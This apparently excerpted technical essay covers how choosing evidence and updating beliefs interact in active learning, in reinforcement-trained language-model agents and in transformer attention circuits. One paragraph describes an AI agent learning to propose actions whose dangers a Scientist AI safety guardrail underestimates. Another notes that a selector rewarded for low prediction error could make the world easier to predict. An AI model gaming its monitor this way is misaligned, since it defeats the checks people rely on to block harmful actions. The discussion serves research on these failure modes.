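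Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, correct this by weighting each example according to how likely the selector was to choose it. If the program will label $M$ of $N$ examples, and it chose the $m$-th with probability $q_m$ from those that remained, the weight is

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right).$$

If the selector chooses uniformly at random, every weight is 1. With 100 labels from a pool of 1,000, the first example chosen gets a weight of about 0.55 if the selector was twice as likely to pick it as random selection would be, and about 1.90 if it was half as likely. The correction is exact on average only if every remaining example had some chance of selection, so it can't fully correct for a selector that always takes its top choice. The learner must also know the selector's probabilities, which a Bayesian wouldn't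 need.

David MacKay noticed the bias in 1992 but dismissed it on the basis of the likelihood principle. Farquhar and colleagues reply that the principle is controversial and that his argument assumes a correct model. The second point seems decisive for the program above, because its model allows only one number for everybody. If the model had a separate number for each kind of person, it would learn 0 and 10 from the same twenty labels, and it wouldn't matter how many of the labels came from each kind.

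The experiments partly fit this explanation. The weights improved linear regression, where a few unusual points can tilt the whole line. They also removed the bias from estimates of a neural network's loss, but networks trained with them did about the same or slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which makes a network's loss on its training data look too low. Choosing hard examples makes it look too high, so the two errors partly cancel, and correcting only one can do harm. The networks had about 80,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the balance could well differ in larger ones. The researchers recommend the weights more firmly for measuring how well a finished model performs, where overfitting is no longer an issue.

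They also cite an observation that datasets often stay in use longer than the algorithms that selected them. A team that inherits an actively chosen dataset without the selection probabilities can't calculate the weights needed to correct for how the data were chosen.

### Building the separation in

Some AI researchers have suggested training the selector and the updater differently. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, would train the selector to choose what to look at or try to predict. The updater, which makes the predictions, would learn only from its prediction errors. Reward could then affect which beliefs the system revises but not in which direction, so it would not directly reinforce a convenient falsehood.

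This seems a real advantage, but it depends on the design. The selector has to commit to each choice before the outcome arrives, and the predictor has to learn from every outcome that follows. Otherwise the selector could discard unwelcome results, like the clinic's office that forwards only the positive ones. The predictor also needs access to whatever the selector based its choices on. Even then, the mix of examples can distort a predictor that minimises its average error, and the predictor can stay wrong indefinitely about things the selector never examines.

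A selector rewarded for low prediction error has an incentive to make the world easier to predict, as Carr's biologist could do by burning her ecosystem. Rewarding improvement in the predictions is safer in this respect, but it trains the selector to suit one predictor, so a designer who replaced the predictor might have to retrain the selector. Turning a prediction problem into a reinforcement-learning problem also makes it harder to prove anything about the result.

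*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories to explain data, and its inference machine uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. The system is supposed to have no goals and take no actions in the world, which would make it close to an updater without a selector.

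Somebody still has to choose the updater's data and questions. Much of the data would be things people wrote, and people choose what to write about for their own reasons. The updater therefore needs theories of why people make the statements they do and whether those statements are true. The design allows for this, since its purpose is to explain observations rather than imitate people. But a neural network can only approximate the ideal answers, and its accuracy on a question will probably depend on what it was trained on, so selection also affects how well the updater works.

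Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates how likely an AI agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The agent then selects the guardrail's questions through the actions it proposes. If its training rewards it for getting actions approved, it will tend to find actions whose dangers the guardrail underestimates. An error rate that looked negligible on ordinary questions could be much higher on the ones the agent selects.

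## What happens when one reward trains both abilities

In most language-model agents, one network both asks the questions and revises the beliefs, and reinforcement learning trains it with a single reward for a correct final answer. Training must then determine which of the agent's many steps deserve credit for the reward, a problem known as *credit assignment*. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, treats this problem as the central bottleneck in training agents that act over many turns.

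Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely illnesses. One question would settle which, and another would reveal nothing. An agent asks the useful question with probability $x$ and takes in the answer with probability $y$. Otherwise it guesses. Its chance of being right is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,xy.$$

If $x$ and $y$ are both 0.1, raising $x$ to 0.2 improves the agent's success rate from 50.5% to 51%, which is hard to detect among so many lucky guesses. If $y$ were 0.9, the same change in $x$ would add 4.5 percentage points. Improving either ability raises the success rate only to the extent that the agent already has the other. Zou and colleagues argue that real agents get stuck this way, and call the problem *information self-locking*.

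### Asking and updating in turn

Zou and colleagues call the two abilities *action selection* and *belief tracking*. At turn $t$ the agent has a belief $b_t$, takes an action $a_t$, receives an observation $o_t$ and moves to a new belief $b_{t+1}$. If $s^*$ is the hidden truth and $\omega$ stands for the network's parameters, the probability of an interaction lasting $H$ turns is

$$p_\omega(b_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\pi^{\text{as}}_\omega(a_t\mid b_t)\;O(o_t\mid s^*,a_t)\;\pi^{\text{bt}}_\omega(b_{t+1}\mid b_t,a_t,o_t).$$

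In each turn, the first factor describes the selector, the second the world and the third the updater. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the gradient, which the training method uses to adjust the parameters, splits into a selection part and an updating part. The world's factor drops out because it doesn't depend on $\omega$. But both parts adjust the same parameters, and the same final reward scales both adjustments.

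In the experiments, the agent alternates between making a query and writing down its revised belief. In one task, it knows each film's scores on several attributes and has to estimate how much weight a user gives each attribute, starting from 0.5 for all of them. In the "gated" version, it picks two films and two or three attributes, and a simulated user says which film is better on those attributes alone. Suppose film A scores 8 for humour and 3 for suspense, while film B scores 4 and 7. If the user adds up weighted scores, a preference for A shows that humour carries more weight than suspense. If A had scored higher on both, the answer would have been predictable, so a query counts as informative only if each film scores higher on at least one of the chosen attributes. The measure of updating is how much closer the estimated weights move to the true ones.

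The other main task is MediQ, the simulated patient interview described earlier. The agent starts with a short case description and must choose among four answers to a medical question. The selection measure counts the new clinical facts each of the agent's questions brings out. The updating measure is the change in the correct answer's lead over its closest rival.

How the agent updates on the answer doesn't affect the selection measures, but its choice of query affects the updating measures, because even a perfect updater can't move closer to the truth after an uninformative answer.

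### Rewards that rise while the questions stay poor

When Zou and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on final rewards alone, its reward rose in both tasks. But it got only slightly better at updating on evidence, and its ability to choose evidence stagnated or got worse.

The swap experiment described earlier helps explain why selection didn't improve. Informative queries correlated much less with reward under the agent's own updater than under a stronger one, so the agent got little reward for asking well. Since the queries stayed fixed, the experiment doesn't show what the agent would have asked with better beliefs.

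They also tested how much the agent relied on the patient by replacing every answer in MediQ with "Unknown".

| | Real answers | All "Unknown" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 |
| After training | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 |

Training raised the score by about 20 points when the patient answered and by 25 points when the patient revealed nothing, so the agent seems mostly to have learned to judge better from the case description. Its belief consistency, a measure of how far it stuck to its initial judgement, rose from 78.7 to 92.8. An agent that starts closer to the truth should revise less, but the trained agent was still wrong in 39% of cases with real answers, so it probably had reason to change its mind more often. The scores in the main MediQ results are lower, at 39.00 before ordinary training and 50.50 after, so the exact figures may vary between runs.

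### How weak abilities hold each other back

Zou and colleagues also prove a theorem about agents that are weak at both abilities. They measure selection by giving the agent's queries to a perfect Bayesian updater, whose beliefs are $\bar b_t$, and averaging how much its probability for the truth rises over the whole interaction. They measure updating by adding up every upward step in the agent's own probability for the truth:

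$$I = \mathbb{E}\big[\bar b_H(s^*)-\bar b_0(s^*)\big],\qquad C=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\max\big(0,\;b_{t+1}(s^*)-b_t(s^*)\big)\Big].$$

$C$ sums only the upward steps, so an agent whose probability goes from 0.3 to 0.5, back to 0.3 and up to 0.5 again scores 0.4, although it ends only 0.2 higher.

Suppose $I$ and $C$ are both below some small thresholds, and training takes a step of size $\eta$. Let $\Delta I$ be any improvement in selection from the selection part of the gradient, and $\Delta C$ any improvement in updating from the updating part. Then

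$$\Delta I \le \eta\,\alpha\,C + o(\eta),\qquad \Delta C\le \eta\,(\beta_I I+\beta_C C)+o(\eta),$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta_I$ and $\beta_C$ are positive constants that depend on the task and $o(\eta)$ is negligible for small steps. In words, the current level of updating limits how fast selection can improve, and the current levels of both abilities limit how fast updating can improve.

If all three constants are 1, the step size is 0.01 and both abilities are at 0.02, one step can raise selection by at most 0.0002 and updating by at most 0.0004. Neither could reach 0.1 in fewer than about 80 steps. The limits rise as the abilities do, so the theorem allows growth that starts slowly, while the learning signal is weak, and then accelerates.

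The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The truth stays fixed during an interaction, and the same query always gets the same answer.
- The expected reward depends on the agent's final probability for the truth, never falls as that probability rises, and changes at a limited rate.
- Harmful changes of belief are equally large on average whichever query the agent makes.
- The expected upward step at any turn is at most a fixed multiple of $C$.
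- From any belief the agent can reach, its remaining queries would give a perfect updater at most a fixed multiple of $I$.
- A difference in belief quality at one turn leads to at most a proportional difference later.
- The gradients of the agent's choice probabilities, and of $I$ and $C$, are bounded, and small parameter changes have approximately linear effects on $I$ and $C$.

The proof also assumes that the agent's future upward steps add up, on average, to no more than a perfect updater would gain starting from the same belief. This assumption rules out an agent that becomes more confident in the truth without evidence. The assumption about harmful changes is doubtful for real patients, because a confusing question can do more damage than a clear one.

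The proof also treats the agent's initial confidence in the truth as fixed. This suits the film task, where every estimate starts at 0.5. It suits MediQ less well, because the agent there apparently earned most of its extra reward by reading the case description better, a source of improvement that the theorem leaves out.

### Critiques of single steps

The proposed remedy, AReW, marks individual steps as good or bad. A query gets a good mark if the reply reveals something or, in the film task, if the query poses a real trade-off. It gets a bad mark if it is uninformative or repeats an earlier query. In the film task, the update after an informative query gets a good mark if the estimate moves closer to the user's true weights. AReW leaves the final reward unchanged but uses these marks to shift credit between steps of the same interaction. With two good marks and three bad ones, each good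 step gains half a unit of credit and each bad step loses a third, so the total credit stays the same.

| Task and model | Ordinary training | Critiques of selection | Critiques of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, three attributes, Qwen-2.5-7B | 18.33 | 32.00 | 80.33 |
| Films, three attributes, Llama-3.1-8B | 11.00 | 73.00 | 77.67 |
| MediQ, Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.50 | 57.25 | 61.25 |
| MediQ, Llama-3.1-8B | 63.50 | 71.75 | 70.75 |
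| Easy troubleshooting, Qwen-2.5-7B | 37.33 | 43.67 | 41.00 |
| Films, all six attributes, Llama-3.1-8B | 6.00 | 56.91 | 54.65 |

Across seven tasks and two models, critiques improved on ordinary training in all 28 comparisons, though in one case by only 0.4 points. Adding critiques of updating to critiques of selection helped in 11 of 14 cases, and the exceptions are the last three rows of the table. In the three-attribute film task, Llama got nearly all of its gain from critiques of selection alone, while Qwen needed both kinds, so the ability that limits an agent can differ between models on the same task.

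Critiques of selection alone also raised the updating scores. The example of the two illnesses suggests a reason: if $x$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the reward for improving $y$ becomes nine times as large. But the updating scores would probably have risen even if the updater hadn't changed, because better queries gave it more useful evidence. To find out whether the updater itself had improved, one would have to test the old and new versions on the same queries.

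According to Zou and colleagues, critiques should help whenever they are right more often than wrong, with more weight on the steps that matter most. They tested this on the three-attribute film task by reversing some of the critiques' marks at random. Reversing 10% of the marks cut Qwen's score from 80.3 to 40.0, but reversing 20% cut it only to 65.0. Reversing half, which leaves no information in the marks, still gave 30.3, compared with 18.3 for ordinary training. These uneven results suggest that scores vary a lot between runs, so the 80.3 may be partly luck. Critiques were more robust when used to shift credit than when added to the reward, which gave only 32.3 with 20% of the marks reversed.

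Rewarding movement towards the truth can penalise a correct update. The doctor's original test misses 20% of ill patients. When it misses one, she should lower her probability of illness from 0.30 to 0.10, but a critic who knew that the patient was ill would mark her down for doing so. This can't happen if answers are never wrong, as the theorem assumes. In MediQ, the critique of an update after an informative answer checks only that the belief moved at least as far as it would have after "Unknown", regardless of direction.

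These models are small and date from 2024. Without this training, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 74.67 on MediQ, higher than either trained model, but only 21.15 on the three-attribute film task. A more capable model may therefore start with usable levels of both abilities in one task but not in another.

### Paying for information

Training can also reward each search for what it contributes. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, have a model answer a question several times with the retrieved documents and several times without them. They group answers that mean the same thing, and reward the search by

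$$r=\ln p(\text{correct group}\mid\text{documents})-\ln p(\text{correct group}\mid\text{no documents}).$$

Their theory defines information gain as a reduction in uncertainty, but rewarding that reduction directly could also reward an agent for becoming certain of a wrong answer. Adding $r$ to the usual reward for correct answers raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks from 29.9% to 34.6% at the best weight. Four other weights gave between 30.4% and 32.7%, with no clear trend as the weight increased, so the best weight's advantage may be partly noise.

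The derivation assumes that how the model reads evidence doesn't depend on what it already believes. That is, $P(o\mid e,b)\approx P(o\mid e)$, where $e$ is the retrieved evidence, $b$ is the prior belief and $o$ is what the model makes of the evidence. Hu and colleagues call this an idealisation and acknowledge that language models can show confirmation bias. The assumption would fail for an agent like the one in MediQ that stuck to its initial judgement.

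Suppose some documents would raise an open-minded reader's probability for the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8. The search that found them would earn a reward of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. If the model updates too little and moves only to 0.25, the same search earns 0.22. The reward now goes to the right step, but it still misses much of the value of a good search when the model updates too little.

*Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage method in which the search reward doesn't depend on the reader. In the first stage, a search earns 1 if the correct answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text and 0 otherwise. The second stage rewards only correct final answers. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 7.0% of interactions had missing, malformed or repeated searches, compared with 23.4% after training on final answers alone. Average accuracy on the same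 seven benchmarks was 36.3%, compared with 33.6% for final answers alone and 35.0% for a single stage that mixed both rewards. The small advantage over mixing is only modest evidence that training should happen in stages.

The stages also affected each other. When the first stage ran for more than about 50 steps, the model's answers suddenly got much worse while its searches kept improving. Starting the second stage after this collapse made training less stable, and the model took much longer to recover. In the second stage, rewarding only answers cut the share of interactions with faulty searches from 14.6% to 7.0%. A final reward can evidently improve selection once the agent searches reasonably well, which is consistent with the theorem.

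*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) gives the two jobs to different agents. A searcher makes queries until it judges that it needs nothing more, and a generator answers from the documents or replies "unknown". If the agents don't share parameters, training one can't directly damage the other's abilities. But an "unknown" can result from a poor search or a poor reading, so the credit assignment problem remains.

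Other methods divide credit more finely. *RICE-PO* (2026) measures whether changing a reasoning step changes what the agent takes from its retrieval, and whether it changes the final reward. The final reward alone is noisy because later steps may have caused the difference. Using both signals worked better on most tasks. *AgentOPSD* (2026) credits each turn according to how that turn changes a running belief about how the episode will end. Its success score was 89.1, compared with 85.9 when it built up that belief one token at a time.

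### Beliefs that agents don't act on

When an agent fails, the final reward can't show whether it updated badly, reasoned badly or chose a bad action. *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (2026) addresses this by having the agent state its belief at each step and training that belief directly, though an agent can still state a good belief and fail to act on it.

In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained agents on visual games such as finding an object hidden under one of several cups. Before each action, the agent writes down which answers are still possible. The simulator contains the rules of the game, so it can compute the exact posterior at every step and determine whether the agent should keep looking or answer. The researchers could then reward good actions, accurate beliefs or both.

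Rewarding a 4-billion-parameter model's actions raised its accuracy on new versions of the training games from 24.5% to 35.3%. Rewarding only its stated beliefs left accuracy nearly unchanged at 24.6%. On two benchmarks the model hadn't trained on, the belief reward alone cut accuracy from 18.2% to 14.6% and from 34.0% to 19.7%.

Rewarding actions helped mainly by teaching the agents not to guess too early. Before training, the three models answered on 3% to 68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own stated beliefs left several answers open. After training, they did so on 0.1% to 2.2% of such turns. Their stated beliefs didn't become consistently more accurate, and each look added about as much evidence as before. Deciding when to stop is part of selection, so training improved the selector chiefly by making it respond to the beliefs the updater was already producing.

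The stated beliefs changed in one respect, even though the reward did not depend on them. At comparable points in a game, trained agents were less likely to name a single answer too early. The training method raises or lowers the probability of a whole turn, including the stated belief, so rewarding the action also affects how the agent describes its belief.

### Two ways the abilities stay connected

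The rules of probability allow the probability of any series of alternating queries and beliefs to be split into one factor for each query and each belief, given everything that came before it. This holds however entangled the agent's workings are. The factorisation that Zou and colleagues use further assumes that each query depends on the past only through the current belief. If "belief" means what the agent writes down, agents that answer while their stated belief leaves several possibilities open are probably violating this assumption. Zou and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the belief as an analytical abstraction, but then nobody can read it directly from the agent's text.

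Factorising is still useful in training because it lets an engineer assign credit to queries and updates separately, but it doesn't make the two abilities independent. In the example of the two illnesses, the reward for improving either $x$ or $y$ would depend on the level of the other even if they belonged to networks that shared no parameters. Judging each query by a standard that doesn't involve the agent's updater, such as whether the retrieved text contains the answer, removes that dependence for the selector.

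When the two abilities share parameters, rewarding only one can still affect the other. For example, when Wang and colleagues trained a model to search for too long, its answers got worse. An engineer who wants to improve selection and updating independently therefore needs separate parameters and a separate standard for judging each. A standard for updating is harder to find, because it requires the true answer or, if evidence can mislead, the correct posterior. Simulators can often supply these, but an agent working on a real question usually has neither.

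## Whether attention and updating are distinct parts of a transformer

The agents in the previous section used a single set of parameters both to choose queries and to revise beliefs, but their network might still do the two jobs in different places. The network is a transformer, whose attention heads give some parts of a text more weight than others. If attention selected the evidence and the rest of the network updated on it, an engineer could inspect each separately, even though one reward had trained both. Attention does have two parts, but one determines where a head reads and the other determines what it copies from there, which is not the same as the division between choosing evidence and updating on it.

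### One attention head

A transformer splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Each layer reads these vectors and adds its results to them. A layer usually has a feed-forward stage, which processes each token's vector separately, and an attention stage, in which several heads move information between tokens in parallel.

A head first multiplies each token's vector $x_j$ by three learned matrices, to get a query, a key and a value:

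$$q_j = W_Q x_j, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j.$$

For the token at position $i$, it then scores the available tokens by how well their keys match that token's query, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}.$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key. If there are two tokens with equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.5. If one score is higher by 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The head computes the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. A fourth matrix, $W_O$, converts this sum into the vector that the head adds to token $i$.

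In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) group the four matrices into two pairs. The *QK circuit* combines the query and key matrices and determines which tokens the head reads. The *OV circuit* combines the value and output matrices and determines what the head writes if it reads a given token. McCormick (2025) quotes their description of the two circuits as "two largely independent computations".

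The matrices within a QK or OV pair have no separate function. Suppose one copy of a model has queries four times as large as another's and keys a quarter as large. The two copies compute identical attention scores, but averaging their query matrices and key matrices separately would produce scores 56% too large. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (Maurya, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore merges whole QK and OV products instead of single matrices.

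The main argument for analysing the two circuits separately is a thought experiment in which a model is run twice. The first run records every attention weight, and the second keeps the attention weights frozen at those values. In a model made only of attention heads, the second run's output is a linear function of the tokens, which is much easier to study. The QK circuit determines the frozen weights, and the OV circuit determines what the model does with them.

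The separation also causes mistakes. One head in a small model might have to help complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "keep" raise the probability of "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit's output doesn't depend on which word is attending to "keep", so the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in one-layer models. This is good evidence that the split within a head is real, since a head that could combine all three words freely could avoid them.

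### When weights and values change together

Freezing the attention weights shows what would happen if only the values changed. In practice, the weights and the values usually both change, because each token's key and value are computed from the same vector.

Suppose a head reads two tokens with a weight of 0.5 each. The first has a value of 1 and the second a value of 0, so the output is 0.5. Then the text changes. The first token's value rises to 3 and its weight to 0.9, while the second token's value stays at 0. The output is now 2.7, an increase of 2.2. For the first token, with $\alpha$ and $v$ as the old weight and value, the increase divides exactly into three parts:

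$$\underbrace{\alpha\,\Delta v}_{0.5\times 2\,=\,1.0} + \underbrace{v\,\Delta\alpha}_{1\times 0.4\,=\,0.4} + \underbrace{\Delta\alpha\,\Delta v}_{0.4\times 2\,=\,0.8}.$$

Changing only the value would have added 1.0, and changing only the weights would have added 0.4. The remaining 0.8 appears only when both change, so it can't be attributed to either change alone.

Researchers can assign the interaction term by convention. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, count it as part of the value change, which in this example would credit values with 1.8 and weights with 0.4. The opposite convention would credit values with 1.0 and weights with 1.2. Both splits are exact, but which change mattered more depends on the convention.

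Attention and updating are also connected across layers, because what one layer writes helps determine where the next one reads. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after a second "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". Some heads first copy information from the first "Aunt" onto the token "Sally", marking it as the name of an aunt. Later heads at the second "Aunt" match their queries against that mark and copy "Sally" forward. When the researchers removed the mark only from the later heads' keys, the model stopped repeating the name and gave generic aunts' names instead.

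The first group's OV output therefore became part of the second group's QK input. Changing one head's attention weights in a running model probably also changes those of other heads downstream. To change the model's answer, Kamath and colleagues had to alter many heads at once, and they suspect that other heads compensate when one stops attending to a token. When they froze the attention of all other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough.

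### Attention weights as explanations

Before researchers studied QK and OV circuits, many treated a model's attention weights as explanations of its predictions. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace disputed this in 2019 by showing that very different weights could often produce almost the same prediction, though they worked mainly with text classifiers older than today's transformers. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year that a prediction can have more than one explanation, and that changing the weights separately for each text is not the same as training a model that uses different weights throughout.

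Attention weights alone don't show how much each token contributes to a head's output, because the head multiplies each weight by a value. A weight of 0.9 on a value of 0 contributes nothing, and a weight of 0.1 on a large value can contribute a lot. Research has moved from asking whether weights explain a model's output to tracing what produces them and testing what happens when they change.

Kamath and colleagues found that leaving out the first of these questions can make an analysis useless. Asked when the Second World War ended and given three options, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose B, 1945. With the attention weights held fixed, the explanation was that the model said "B" because it had attended to "B". Analyzing the QK circuit showed that the heads responsible had matched a "correct answer" feature, a pattern of activity that marked the right option. The model had apparently already judged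 the options, and the attention weights followed from that judgment.

In another case, the judgement seems to happen in the attention weights. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow, and "No" if the colour is red. The researchers expected it to recall the banana's colour and compare that with the colour in the question, but found no clear sign of this. Instead, one set of heads attends strongly to "banana" when the colour fits, and a different set does so when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries flipped the answer to "No". The QK circuit here checks a claim against the model's stored information about bananas, which is closer to evaluating evidence than to selecting it.

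### Transformers that match exact posteriors

Attention weights may carry out part of a judgement, so it helps to study tasks where the correct judgement is known exactly. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained small transformers on four such tasks, which they call "Bayesian wind tunnels". They used new random problems throughout training so that the models couldn't succeed by memorising answers.

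In the first task, a random rule pairs each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs. The model sees some of the pairs and has to predict the output for a new input. After 16 pairs, four outputs remain, and the model should give each a probability of 1/4, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. The second task uses a *hidden Markov model*, in which a hidden state jumps at random among five possibilities and gives off noisy signals. The model being tested has to track that state. In the third, the model estimates a linear relationship from six noisy examples. The fourth tests whether it can recall which of 16 targets went with a given cue.

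The transformer's uncertainty differed from the correct figure by an average of 0.003 bits in the first task and 0.000075 bits in the second. Its predictions in the third were close to the exact Bayesian ones, and it recalled every target in the fourth. A model can have the correct uncertainty but the wrong probabilities, because one that gave 0.9 to the wrong option and 0.1 to the right one would be as uncertain as one that did the reverse. Direct comparisons of the probabilities also found small differences, with a total variation distance of 0.027 for new inputs in the first task and 0.018 in the second.

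The smallest error also depended on the training set-up. Another transformer of about the same size, used to compare architectures, had an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden-state task, while Mamba, which has no attention heads, had an error of 0.024 bits. On the first task, an older recurrent network without attention had an error of 0.009 bits, compared with 0.007 for the transformer in that comparison. A network can therefore update accurately on some problems without attention. Attention had a clearer advantage in recall, where Mamba reached 97.8% after much longer training and the recurrent network did no better than chance.

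Removing parts of the transformer showed what attention contributes there. In the first task, removing any one layer raised the error more than tenfold, and one head in the first layer mattered far more than any other. For the hidden-state task, the researchers also trained a version with no attention in its top two layers:

| Length of sequence | Full transformer, error in bits | No attention in top two layers |
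|---|---|---|
| 20, as in training | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
| 30 | 0.013 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.029 | 1.79 |

Without late attention, the model still did well at the length it had trained on, but its estimates became much less accurate on longer sequences. An error of 1.79 is very large, since five equally likely states amount to only 2.32 bits of uncertainty.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that attention mostly routes information and that the feed-forward layers do most of the numerical updating. Their evidence for the claim about feed-forward layers comes from a *probe*, a simple formula fitted to read the correct uncertainty off the model's internal vectors. The readings improved most across feed-forward layers. This evidence is only suggestive, because a probe shows where a quantity becomes easy to read, which may not be where the network computes it.

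Even on their account, routing does some of the updating. In the first task, early layers spread their attention widely, while deeper ones concentrated it on the possibilities that the evidence hadn't ruled out. Conditionalisation works by ruling out possibilities. The experiments also don't test selection before observing, since every model received the whole sequence and couldn't choose what came next.

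### How scores and values train each other

A second paper by the same researchers asks how training produces this arrangement. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, work out how a single head's scores and values change when training reduces the model's loss $L$. Let $u_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's weighted sum at position $i$, so that moving the sum against $u_i$ lowers the loss. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the changes are

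$$\Delta s_{ij} = -\eta\,\alpha_{ij}\Big(u_i\cdot v_j - \sum_r \alpha_{ir}\,u_i\cdot v_r\Big), \qquad \Delta v_j = -\eta \sum_i \alpha_{ij}\,u_i.$$

The first equation raises the score of any token whose value would help more than the current average. The second moves each value in the direction that would help the positions that attend to it, in proportion to their attention weights. The first equation therefore contains the current values, and the second contains the current attention weights.

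In the earlier two-token example, read from a single position, a higher output would lower the loss if $u = -1$. With weights of 0.5 and values of 1 and 0, the first token's score then rises by $0.25\eta$. If its value were 3, the score would rise three times as fast. If the two values were equal, neither score would change, because it wouldn't matter which token was read. The first token's value rises by $0.5\eta$ at a weight of 0.5 and by $0.9\eta$ at a weight of 0.9. This dependence of score changes on values, and of value changes on weights, resembles the coupling between asking and updating under a shared reward, but it operates inside a single head.

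The equations also help explain why attention often settles early in training. Once the first token has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 3, the average is already close to that token's value, so its score rises by only $0.27\eta$ per step while its value still rises by $0.9\eta$. In general, the scores stop changing when all the tokens a head attends to are about equally helpful, but the values keep changing as long as error remains. In the pairing task, attention changed little between 100,000 and 150,000 training steps, but over the same period the head outputs spread out along a curve ordered by uncertainty and the model's predictions became more accurate, especially when few possibilities remained.

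This separation is in time and only partial, because the values improve under whatever attention weights the head has already learned. Agarwal and colleagues compare the process to expectation–maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between guessing which source produced each data point and re-estimating the sources. The comparison is only an analogy, since the head changes its scores and values simultaneously. In a simulation, a head with a tenfold higher learning rate for values took about 430 steps to reach the loss that ordinary training reached in 1,000. They did not test a higher rate for all parameters, so some of the gain may come from taking larger steps. The derivation also covers one head in isolation, whereas the other layers would normally be changing too.

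### Why a head is not a selector with an updater attached

When an agent chooses a question to ask a patient, the choice depends on the whole network, including the OV circuits and feed-forward layers. So we can't treat the QK circuit as the selector and the OV circuit as the updater. Attention weights range only over tokens already in the text, so at most they select among evidence the model has already observed. A token with a low weight in one head may still affect the output, because another head may attend to it or an earlier layer may have copied its content elsewhere, as happened with the first "Aunt".

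The updater doesn't correspond to the values either. In the training equations, "updating a value" means adjusting parameters over many examples, whereas conditionalisation, if a transformer does it, happens while the trained model processes a single text with its parameters fixed. At that stage, a value is just the information a token supplies to any position that attends to it. Where researchers have found a posterior, many heads and feed-forward layers produce it together.

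### Reading and writing in larger models

The wind-tunnel transformers had fewer than three million parameters. Zou, Sun and colleagues studied models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, using a task in which the text never changes. They added a pattern representing a concept to the model's internal vector at one of ten tokens, or at none, and asked the model which token they had altered.

Thirty-two "gate" heads strongly influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router" heads influenced which position it named. When the researchers gave the gate heads outputs from a change at one position and the router heads outputs from a change at another, the models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. The separation was incomplete, because both groups affected how often the model reported anything. It was also a separation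 between groups of heads rather than between the QK and OV circuits within each head.

Within the gate heads, the two circuits were hard to separate. Removing the part of the output change that the researchers assigned to values hurt accuracy more than removing the part they assigned to attention. But they included the joint effect in the value part, so the result doesn't show that values matter more by themselves. A more informative comparison is between concepts that the models located well and concepts they located badly. The leading changes in the heads' value computations were only 1.04 to 1.22 times as large for the well-located concepts, while the match between those changes and the attention weights was 1.13 to 3.85 times as strong. The two groups differed mainly in how well weights and values fitted together, which can't be measured by examining either alone.

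The attention head may not be the right unit for this analysis. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, broke the matrices of a 67-million-parameter model into simpler pieces and found that a single QK computation often spans several heads. One query piece and one key piece together make many heads attend to the tokens just before the current one. Removing the query piece sharply reduced this attention in every head where it had been strong. The OV circuits of those heads seem to extract largely different information from the tokens, although the evidence for this is weak. If they do, one rule for where to attend serves several kinds of content, which would be a point in favour of separation.

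A second pair of pieces makes heads read earlier punctuation and line breaks. In this case, the OV pieces most closely associated with the pair also respond to punctuation. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model uses this information for tasks such as closing brackets. Although the QK and OV parts are distinct sets of parameters, training has apparently fitted them to the same task.

Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, tries to make the OV side readable from the start. An ordinary value is a list of numbers with no fixed scale, so a single entry doesn't mean much. Oskin passes each entry through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1, so that it can represent how strongly a feature is present at a token. Training penalties then push the entries towards 0 or 1. Oskin leaves the output matrix unconstrained. An earlier design tied each head's output to the vocabulary instead,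 and its values collapsed into constants that detected nothing.

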